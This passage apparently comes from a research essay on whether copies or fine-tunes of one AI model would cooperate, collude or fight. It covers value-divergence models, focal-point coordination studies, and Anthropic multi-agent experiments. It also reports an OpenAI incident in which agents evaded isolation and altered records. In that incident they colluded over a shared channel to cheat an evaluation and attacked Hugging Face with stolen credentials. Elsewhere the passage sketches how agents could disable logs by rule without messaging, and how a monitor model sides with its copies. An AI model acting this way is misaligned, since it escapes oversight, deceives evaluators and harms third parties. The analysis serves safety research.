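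They also simulated two objectives whose formulas differed in only one number. Each objective scored a recommendation algorithm by how well it satisfied a user over 100 rounds, as the user's tastes shifted toward whatever they had already seen. One objective assumed that tastes were ten times as resistant to change as the other did. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The best version under the second objective scored 56,539 on it, while the first objective's top-ranked version scored only 986 on the second. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this compelling evidence about real systems. The two objectives also differ in a factual assumption rather than a value, so systems with the same final goal could diverge like this if they had different beliefs.

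The outcome can be worse when the difference depends on how much B values an option. In one example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large differences tend to occur where *G* is small, and maximising *M* pushes *G* toward its minimum rather than its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the loss has no limit.

There is little evidence about which distribution fits real AI systems. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to sampled text and found them broadly consistent with light tails. But these models score pieces of text, whereas a system with goals about the world would choose among outcomes of very different sizes. Similarity scores like those of Mazeika and colleagues do not answer the question either, because two models can agree closely on 500 outcomes and still disagree enormously about a rare outcome not on the list.

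### A good that only one system values

Values can also diverge without any extreme outliers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose objective leaves out some of the things another party cares about. In the paper's main example, a recommendation system can produce advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, varied content and community wellbeing. Limited attention forces it to trade these off. The paper represents this limit by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100.

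Suppose B values the sum of all four goods. Its best outcome is 5 units of each, for a total of 20. Now suppose A values only the first three, and no good can fall below zero. A produces 5.77 units of each good it values and no community wellbeing, because it could always move any resources still spent on wellbeing to something it values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the same thing happens whenever such an agent settles on a final state, as long as it always prefers more of the goods it values and every good uses some of the shared resources.

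B still gets a total of 17.3, or 87% of its best outcome, because the other three goods partly make up for the lack of community wellbeing. If B's utility were instead the product of the four amounts, B would value its own best outcome at 625 and A's at zero. Yudkowsky's examples resemble the second case, because he thinks that no amount of pleasure can make up for the complete loss of novelty or of contact with reality. A value missing from one system therefore ruins the outcome for the other only if nothing else can make up for the loss.

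A system that cares even slightly about the missing good may do much less damage. If A gives wellbeing a tenth of the weight it gives each of the other goods, B gets 18% of its best outcome under the product rule instead of nothing. A blog post, *On the fragility of values*, similarly argues that an agent that maximised the sum of complete human values and some foreign goal would probably still create a good world. On this view, values are fairly robust once an agent has them in full, even though attempts to define them are fragile. A reader added that a good can be abundant even if no one is trying to maximise it, just as the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without aiming to. A fine-tune that keeps its parent's values and gains a new one may therefore threaten the parent less than a fine-tune that loses a value.

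A and B may both gain at first, even when A ignores something that B needs. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, overall utility rises until A, in pursuing its objective, uses too much of the resources that the other goods need. Two related AIs might similarly both benefit from more computing power and less supervision, and come into conflict only over how to use them.

### When fighting would pay

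A difference in values leads to conflict only if at least one system expects to do better by fighting than by giving way. Suppose B's preferred world is worth 1 to it and A's preferred world is worth *v*. If they fight, B wins with probability *p*, and the fighting destroys a share *c* of everything, whoever wins. Then B prefers fighting to giving way if

(1 − *c*)(*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*) > *v*

With even odds, this becomes *c* < (1 − *v*)/(1 + *v*). If A's world is worth 0.9 to B, B does better by fighting than surrendering only if the fight destroys less than about 5% of everything. If A's world is worth nothing to B, fighting is better unless it destroys everything. The table applies the formula to the earlier examples.

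| Relationship between A and B | Value of A's world to B | Fighting pays B if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian values with a correlation of 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| A ignores one of four goods that B adds together | 0.87 | 7% |
| A gives a tenth of the usual weight to a good that B cannot replace | 0.18 | 70% |
| Two objectives in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation | 0.02 | 97% |
| A ignores a good that B cannot replace | 0 | 100% |

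B's decision to fight also depends on its chance of winning. If that chance is only 10% and A's world is worth 0.9 to B, fighting is worthwhile only if it destroys less than about 1% of the value at stake. Copies with indexical goals can fall anywhere in the table, because B may place no value on a world in which A gets the reward, even if their goals are worded identically.

Even if neither system wants to fight because the losses would be too great, each would still prefer the other to give way. Each might then threaten to fight in the hope that the other backs down, and they could end up at war.

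The biggest omission in this example is that A and B could make a deal. Suppose they divide the resources equally, and each pursues its own goal with its half. If value is proportional to resources, B gets half of its best world and half of A's, which is worth (1 + *v*)/2. B would expect the same value from an evenly matched fight that destroyed nothing. If a fight would destroy anything, both systems therefore do better with the deal, even if they consider each other's goals worthless. If one is stronger, they can divide the resources according to their chances of winning.

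Two systems that understand this would fight only if something prevented a deal. The political scientist James Fearon described the main obstacles in a 1995 article on why states go to war. Each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Each may also fear that the other will grow stronger and then break the agreement. Or what they both want may be impossible to divide, such as control of a single system that can override every other.

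A deal would be easier to reach if either system could satisfy most of its goal with a small share of the resources. If B can get 99% of the value it could have from one data centre, it has little reason to risk that for a thousand more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an agent's gains no longer come at another party's expense if the agent leaves the goods outside its objective at their starting levels and values the rest as the other party does. A could similarly promise to leave alone whatever B needs, so that they would not have to divide everything. But B would have to list those things and be able to check that A kept its word.

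The example also leaves out people. Suppose A's preferred world is worth 0.9 to B and a world under human control is worth 0.2. B would then prefer A's control to human control, even if A promised it nothing in return. Differences in values that might matter a great deal after a takeover could therefore do little to stop the systems from cooperating beforehand, unless B expected a destructive war to follow.

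### Goals that a system has not yet worked out

The calculation assumes that each system knows what it wants and how much it would value the other's world. Carlsmith considers a related problem in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on AIs that pretend to be aligned during training to gain power later. He asks whether such an AI, if it expects training to change its goals slightly, would still want its future self, or whichever AI replaces it, to have power. The same reasoning applies to a sibling with slightly different goals because, as he notes, the AI need not regard its successor as itself, as long as it wants the same results.

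Carlsmith suggests two reasons why an AI might accept a successor with slightly different values. First, the successor's success might be worth less to the AI but still worth something. An AI that wants paperclips would lose a little if its successor wanted only blue ones and spent resources on paint, but it would still much prefer that successor to an agent with no interest in paperclips. Second, the AI might not mind the change at all, just as people usually accept that new books and relationships will change their values somewhat. Carlsmith finds it fairly plausible that AIs would have some of this tolerance by default, since an agent that could not accept small changes would struggle to achieve anything if its goals often shifted. He is less sure that this tolerance extends to goals about what happens after training.

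The changes may not be small, however. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make them better at stacking. The altruist might end up caring more about bricks than about people. Similarly, if a company trained one copy of an altruistic model to stack bricks and another to run a factory farm, the two copies' values might end up having little in common.

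The hidden goals of related AIs may also diverge during training. If an AI performs well only to gain power later, many different long-term goals would lead to equally good performance. Training could then turn a desire for paperclips into a desire for staples without changing the AI's score. Two fine-tunes of one scheming model could therefore drift toward different goals while both continued to scheme.

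An AI might hold the philosophical view that its true values are those it would have after an ideal process of reflection, rather than its current goals. Carlsmith mentions that such an AI might not mind small changes to its goals if it expected reflection to lead to the same values either way. Related AIs could then see each other as allies despite their present differences.

But reflection could also make their values diverge. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's point that the world corrects false beliefs but does not correct goals in the same way. An agent that misjudges a bridge's strength will find out when the bridge falls, but an agent that chooses honesty over kindness when the two conflict may never meet any evidence against its choice. If the result depends on small details of how each system reflects, two nearly identical systems could reach very different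 conclusions.

The same question underlies the disagreement between Redwood Research and a reader about whether an AI that is unsure of its own values should also doubt that other AIs share them. Redwood Research reasoned that two misaligned AIs are unlikely to have the same goals if training draws those goals at random from a wide range that would all produce good performance. Another reader asked why this should be obvious. It follows if the draws are independent, but a shared lineage is a reason to think they are not, because two fine-tunes of the same model may have inherited the result of a single draw.

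A simple model shows what each side of this disagreement assumes. Suppose B thinks that reflection could lead it to any of ten goals with equal probability. Let *q* be the probability that the outcome depends only on what A and B have in common, such as their weights. Otherwise, each system arrives at one of the ten goals independently. The probability that they reach the same goal is then

*q* + (1 − *q*)/10

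If *q* is 1, B has no idea what it will value but is certain that A will value the same thing. If *q* is 0, the probability that they agree is only 10%. B is equally unsure of its own values in both cases, so it cannot infer from this uncertainty alone whether A will agree. If *q* is 0.5, the probability of agreement is 55%. If B would consider any other goal worthless, a world controlled by A is worth 0.55 to it on average, and a fight that B has a 50% chance of winning is worthwhile only if it destroys less than 29% of everything.

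B could do better by waiting until both have reflected. Suppose fighting would destroy 20% of everything. B can expect 0.55 if it gives way now, 0.62 if it fights now, and 0.73 if it waits and then fights only if their goals turn out to differ. But waiting helps only if A waits too and neither gains a decisive advantage in the meantime.

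## Can related models choose the same action without communicating?

Two copies of a model with the same goal may have several equally good ways to achieve it. If a method works only when both copies choose it, and they cannot send each other messages, each has to predict what the other will choose. People face the same problem and solve it surprisingly often.

### Focal points

Suppose two people in separate rooms each name a number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. If both name 37, neither could do better by changing only their own number. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The other 99 matching pairs are equilibria too, and every match wins the same prize, so the players can't use the theory to choose among them. If both chose at random, they would match 1% of the time.

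*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that players who ignore the names of the options and their own names can only choose at random with equal probabilities. With *n* options, two such players match once in *n* attempts on average. People trying to name the same number do better than this because they tend to choose numbers such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out like this a focal point. An option can stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. When two people win only if they call the same side of a coin, they usually succeed by calling heads, although they would also win if both called tails.

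*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) describes focal points with a salience function *S*(*e*), which measures how much an equilibrium *e* stands out to a player. The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest value. Two players with different salience functions may each have an obvious choice and still choose differently. Copies of a model compute salience with the same weights, so they should often agree if their contexts are similar. They might even agree on options that no person would find salient, because weights contain arbitrary associations left over from their random starting values.

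### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

The coordination index is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If *n* players take part and *m*<sub>j</sub> of them choose option *j*, then

CI = Σ<sub>j</sub> *m*<sub>j</sub>(*m*<sub>j</sub> − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

For example, if ten players split five, three and two among three options, the index is (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 0.31. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and equals the number of options if everyone agrees.

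Aharon and colleagues used the normalised index to compare more than 20 models with people from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, which had about 50 participants each. Each city had its own set of 14 multiple-choice questions. The instructions were to pick any option, guess what a partner would choose, or try to choose the same option as a partner. The researchers asked each question 30 times in each of three random option orders, for a total of 90 runs per question.

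The main comparison pools seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When asked only to pick an option, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Their advantage shrank when they were asked to guess or coordinate. They remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. One Nottingham question offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5. The models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when they were not trying to coordinate.

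Models from the same family agreed with each other more than models in the mixed group did. The table gives the average normalised index for people, for three Llama models and for two Qwen models.

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
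| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues write that people still outperformed single model families at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions, but Llama did better than people on both in these averages. Much of the human advantage in Nottingham may therefore be due to the mixing of model families.

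The researchers varied how long the GPT-oss models reasoned before answering and found no clear improvement from longer reasoning. At the highest setting, the larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the shuffled list. If all 90 runs did this and each of the three orders began with a different option, the index would be only 3 × 30 × 29 / (90 × 89), or 0.33. Copies that reason identically can thus make different choices because of a trivial difference in context.

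A change of context can also lead models to make the same choice. When the prompt placed the models in Nottingham and asked what a person from there would choose, the mixed group matched or surpassed people at coordinating. On a question about times of the week, nearly all the models then chose Saturday night, as people had.

### Agreement by habit

Models can give the same answer without trying to match each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Artificial Hivemind* using open-ended requests, which have many equally good answers. They had 25 models answer 100 such requests 50 times each. A separate model then turned every answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings would have a high cosine similarity.

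When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival developers, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

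These scores are high partly because the models were answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues give a similarity of about 0.11 for answers to different requests, but only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

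Labelling the ideas in the answers avoids the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Two random answers would therefore both mention a river about 65% of the time. People have made this comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often they would make it today. The models' agreement may just reflect human writing, but it would help them coordinate either way. When the prompt asked for something other than what most models would write, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% across twelve subjects.

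Agents also tend to make the same choices in longer tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that ran on the same model and started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 named theirs "mvp-game-loop". If the other 12 names were all different, the coordination index would be 18 × 17 / (30 × 29), or 0.35, and any matches among them would raise it. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

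Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they will not all be Claude models. The software company's three thousand programming agents would share a model but work on different customers' databases, so they would probably agree less than the 30 game-makers did.

### Choosing what others will choose

Researchers can separate habit from deliberate matching by asking the same question with and without a reward for agreement. Ballestero and colleagues did this with 16 models and 301 people, asking for a city, a colour, a letter and nine other things. In one version players could give any valid answer, in another they won by matching a partner, and in the last they won by differing. Each model answered every version of every question 50 times with no shared memory. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

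| Pair of players | Any answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Two copies of Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Gemma's agreement looks like the result of habit alone, since it hardly changed with the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, like most of the models, adjusted its answers to the task. Across all the models, the number 1 made up 5.8% of the answers when any positive number would do, but 78.8% when the aim was to match. A model that repeated its usual answer would not have made this change. In their written reasoning, the models also referred much more often to what would be salient to the other player.

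Two copies of a model, with identical weights, made the same choice more often than two different models did, but different models still matched more often than two people did. This suggests that common training data and common ideas about what stands out could help systems from rival companies coordinate.

When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy instead of "another LLM", agreement in the matching game rose by only 1.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Copies may agree because they reason alike about any partner, without drawing conclusions from their shared identity.

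Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of games in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026). They told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and instructed each copy to maximise its own reward in a single round without communication. A score of 0 meant the copies did as well together as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 meant the best possible joint result. Averaged over game sizes, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma.

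Defection is the dominant strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, so a positive score there means that the copies cooperated at least some of the time despite their instructions. We would expect this if each copy treated its own choice as evidence about the other's, but training to be cooperative could have the same effect. The scores also compare the copies' play with an equilibrium rather than with the same model's play against a stranger, so they cannot show how much the information about the partner contributed.

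Prices can also help competing agents coordinate. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each bought at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, buyers in such a market choose the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

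The pricing experiment is weaker evidence than the matching games that agents can predict one another's choices, because each agent could see the others' prices and copy them. Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, since fierce competition may also lead to them. But the experiment suggests that blocking messages may not be enough to isolate agents that can see the results of one another's actions.

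### When identical choices do harm

Some tasks require agents to choose differently from each other. Two drones that search the same valley leave another unsearched, and two programmers who fix the same bug waste half their effort. If two copies always give the same output to the same input, they get the best result in a game that rewards matching and the worst in one that rewards differing. Even with some randomness, copies in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues agreed 27% of the time when agreeing lost them the reward, compared with 4% for people.

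The models could produce many other answers. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. Higher randomness settings did not remove the gap between models and people, and the lowest settings made copies agree more often in every version of the task.

Such agreement can be harmful, as Anthropic saw when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Unrelated agents might also flood a queue, because each has a reason to send requests more often than the rest. Flooding is more likely with similar agents, because few of them will wait or try another method.

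Communication does not always prevent this kind of failure. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. When a group of agents had to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

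### A plan with a time and a target

Misaligned agents would need to agree on more than the answer to one question. To switch off the software company's activity logs together, for example, they might have to choose the same server, act at the same moment and divide the work. None of these experiments tests whether copies can settle on such a plan without communicating. They show that models often agree by habit, and that many can choose an option because another player is likely to choose it.

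Each additional choice makes agreement less likely. If two copies agree 72% of the time on each of the target, the time and the method, and these choices are independent, they agree on all three only 37% of the time. Full agreement also becomes less likely as the group grows. On a question where the coordination index is 0.72, the most popular answer has a share of between 72% and 85%, so ten copies would all agree at most 19% of the time. But if all three thousand programming agents faced the question, about 2,160 or more would give the same answer. So a plan that needs only a large majority might work even when a plan that needs every member of a small team would fail.

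The matching games also removed much of the difficulty of coordinating. The researchers told every player that it had a partner, what the options were and that a match would win. An agent in ordinary use would have to think of the plan on its own and judge whether other agents had thought of it at about the same time.

The agent would also risk acting alone. Let *G* be what it gains if the plan succeeds and *L* what it loses if too few others join in and the company catches it. Acting is better than doing nothing only if the probability that enough others act is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If being caught is three times as bad as success is good, that probability must be above 75%. The closest of the tested games is the stag hunt, in which players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than by playing safe. Two small open models in the study by Sinishaw and colleagues,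 Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in games of this kind. They were playing for points with one partner they knew to be a copy, so their scores are weak evidence of what risks they would take among thousands of agents.

Larger groups did worse in that study. Eleven open models also played games with four to six agents in two teams. When each agent had three possible actions, nearly all the models scored below the benchmark in nearly every type of game. The researchers left out the two frontier models because of the cost, so these results do not show whether stronger models would have the same difficulty.

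Copies with the same information also have trouble dividing work, because they tend to choose the same job. Several open models scored below −0.5 when two copies had to choose different actions, close to the worst possible result. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two players with identical instructions could not reliably score that high, because their best option is to choose at random, and they would sometimes match. But the researchers ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a model could use those labels to assign each copy a different action.

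Agents in a company's system often have labels, such as a number, a customer's name or a start time. A rule such as "even-numbered agents copy the files and odd-numbered agents disable the logs" would divide the work without a message if every agent arrived at the same rule. The agents would then have to match on a rule, and copies are better at matching than at dividing work.

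## What have copies of one model done when they could interact?

Copies that can exchange messages do not have to guess what the others will choose, but they may still misunderstand one another, refuse to help or fight. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions, and they sabotaged one another. In an incident at OpenAI the same year, hundreds of agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and attacked another company together.

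### Three copies, three languages

Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three instances of one model worked on the same Python program, which ran on a machine all three could access. Each had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

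Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing its work on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and planted malicious code that appeared to come from someone else. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a solution.

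| Model | Outcome of the 120 episodes |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by force first and then by truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, in some cases after a lockout |

The agents reached the truces after realising that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result even though this meant abandoning their users' instructions.

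The agents' contexts gave them incompatible goals, because each was assigned a different language for the same program, and they fought despite having identical weights. They may not have recognised one another as copies, since one Mythos Preview agent worried about harming "real colleagues". Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals.

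### Copies with the same assignment

Copies can also work together badly even when they share a goal. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours, and all the games were poor. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work.

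Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Most groups therefore failed to share the facts that only one agent knew, or to act on them.

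Teamwork did better in a search for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code assigned to the lone agents, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group did find flaws that the lone agents missed.

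### How OpenAI's agents found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each to work alone. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task without being told.

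Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed signs of other agents on a server they all used to install software. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. While doing this, agents got around OpenAI's isolation measures, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained records the agents had altered.

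Agents had set up channels like this before. In June, agents were leaving one another messages on the same server, and OpenAI wiped the server on 6 July. New agents started the next evening without the old messages, and within a day some had begun communicating again. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising such channels since at least May. Because the behavior returned after the messages were deleted, it probably comes from the weights, although agents in the same situation might also discover the same solution independently.

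About 95% of the agents in the attack that followed ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters for dangerous hacking requests turned off. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the internal model, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the two models are related.

Most of the agents' work was based on a shared mistake. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they expected. Communicating with each other didn't correct the mistake, and newcomers learned it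 from the channel.

### From a shared channel to a shared attack

The agents came to think that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have records explaining the scoring. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract private files from the company's servers. After another agent reproduced this and posted the result, hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. About 700 agents eventually took part. Many stopped running for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

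The share of copies that joined the attack depends on which copies are counted. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined, though some may have helped only briefly. The 700 participants were about 58% of all the agents that used the channel during the investigation period. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the participants were at most 3.5% of the total.

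The 90% figure therefore describes agents that had already spent hours cheating together. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to explore the server and might never have seen an invitation. The agents that stayed on the channel were also the most likely to find its projects worthwhile. Nobody knows how many of the other agents would have joined if they had found the channel.

METR had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, around 8 to 9 a.m. on 11 July. An agent could have more than one reason.

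| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring system or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restart the target program | 25 |
| Help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents could therefore expect the attack to help with their own tasks. But METR did not check the classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, did most of the analysis. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception. Investigators who need a model to read millions of words about its own copies have the same problem as a company that uses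 one copy to monitor another.

### Duplicates and short messages

Agents with the same task formed teams with their "exact duplicates". The agent that started the channel met one of its duplicates about ten hours after its first message. The duplicate had much more of its computing budget left, so the older agent sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. The duplicate became the channel's main organiser. While active, it issued about 10% of all assignments, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received an assignment that originated with it.

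Besides sharing weights, these duplicates had the same target, obstacle and instructions, so one agent's notes were immediately useful to the other. Agents with different tasks also cooperated, because a general way to deceive the scoring system would have helped all of them.

Many messages were strings of abbreviations that METR's investigators found hard to interpret without more context, but other agents often seemed to understand them at once. METR suggests that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, shared a lot of implicit context. This fits Hebbar's argument that models with similar internal representations can communicate more easily. A researcher could test that argument by giving models from other developers the same task instructions and asking them what the messages mean.

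Agents also had the same ideas independently. One agent created a personal mailbox on the channel because the main list had become too long. It announced the mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own for the same reason, and other agents adopted that version. This resembles the matching choices that copies make without communicating, but people with the same long list might also think of mailboxes.

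### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could permanently break the volunteer's target program or crash the volunteer itself. One agent agreed to test whether a crash would restart its environment, announced the test and never posted again. The others soon warned everyone not to repeat the test. Organisers appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to take such risks.

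Recruits sometimes hesitated. One promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told the recruit that its own score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. The recruit reasoned that keeping its promise would be fair and would benefit many agents, and it appears to have run the experiment.

Self-sacrifice was often cheap. The agents believed that any of them that had seen its flag by the shortcut would fail regardless, so these agents thought they had little left to lose. One that still had a very large budget described its own utility as "maybe already near zero" before agreeing to help. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing its task and would give this up to raise the chances of *n* other agents by *d* each. If it values another agent's success *c* times as much as its own, it should volunteer when

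*n* × *c* × *d* > *p*

Suppose an agent gives up a 5% chance of its own success to raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. This is worthwhile if it values another agent's success at least about 1/60 as much as its own. If its own chance is 50%, the threshold rises to about 1/6. The sacrifices METR describes could therefore come from a weak concern for others, combined with exaggerated hopes of what the experiments would achieve.

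At least one agent protected its own task. It had proposed a device that would let agents send the group information about the scoring after their own runs ended, and several others used it despite the risk to their results. When its own turn came, the agent estimated that the device had more than a 10% chance of ruining its result, and removed it minutes before finishing.

Even so, narrow self-interest does not explain everything the agents did. METR noticed no agents that used the group's findings while avoiding work for it, and explicit trades of favours were rare. Agents whose runs were about to end left notes and tools that could only benefit others. In their reasoning, some called this altruistic or said it would help their "peers".

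### Quarrels, impostors and a refusal

The agents developed rules for managing their projects. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. In one team, the owner of an important file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded a replacement. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and let it stay in charge.

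Such rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as permission. Another found that someone had changed its work despite its request to hold off, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. These conflicts were less severe than those in Anthropic's experiment, but the agents could still get in each other's way while pursuing the same goal.

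Agents also had no reliable way to tell who had written a message in the channel. On 13 July, an agent admitted accidentally posting under another's name and triggering an unintended action. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which show that a message came from whoever first claimed a particular name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

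The signatures could link a message to an earlier one, but they could not prove that the author was a copy of the same model or a faithful ally. Copies also cannot identify one another by style alone, because any other copy can write the same way.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR describes one that concluded the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. When one agent asked permission to email a researcher for access to private data, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first obeyed. These agents differed in what they considered morally acceptable, even though nearly all agents in the incident ran on the same model.

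METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some thought it was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, while others raised their concerns on the channel instead. By then, the agents seem to have regarded the group as an authority.

### Messages between separate runs of Mythos 5

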